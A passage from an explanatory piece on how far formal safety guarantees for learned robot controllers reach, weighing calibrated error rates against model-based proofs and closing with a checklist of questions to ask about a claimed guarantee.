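A sceptic could say that these methods' proofs apply only to the robot's model of the world. If the model leaves out the stiffness of a bag, the proof doesn't cover spilling. Nakamura and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their practical method "currently lacks formal assurances" because the world model, the failure network and the value function can all be wrong.

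One reply is that every guarantee in this field depends on a model, and even the vertical quadrotor's equations left out the fan. Calibration at least provides a measured error rate for a learned model, which a designer's guess at a disturbance bound does not. For a task such as handling an open bag, the realistic alternative may also be no safety filter, and reducing spills from 11 to 4 is useful even without a formal guarantee.

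The reply is only partly convincing. An engineer can compare a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² with the strength of a fan, but an error in a latent state has no physical unit, so the engineer can't easily judge which physical changes a bound on it would cover. The latent state may also omit something that matters, such as where the sweets lie inside the bag. "Risk reduction" is a fair name for these methods, with a measured error rate for conditions like those in the recordings. Whether they deserve a stronger name depends on how reliably the robot can recognise that conditions have changed.

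### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

- Which disturbances, sensor range and starting states does it assume, and does anything check them during operation?
- Does it cover the time between readings and the delay before a command takes effect?
- How large an error in the estimated state does it allow, and did the tests use motion capture?
- What may other people and vehicles do, and is there still a safe command if they do the worst?
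- Is any stated probability for one moment, one plan or a whole working day?
- Which data produced the error bounds, and what does the robot do when its surroundings no longer resemble them?
- Did the version covered by the proof run on the real robot, at full speed?
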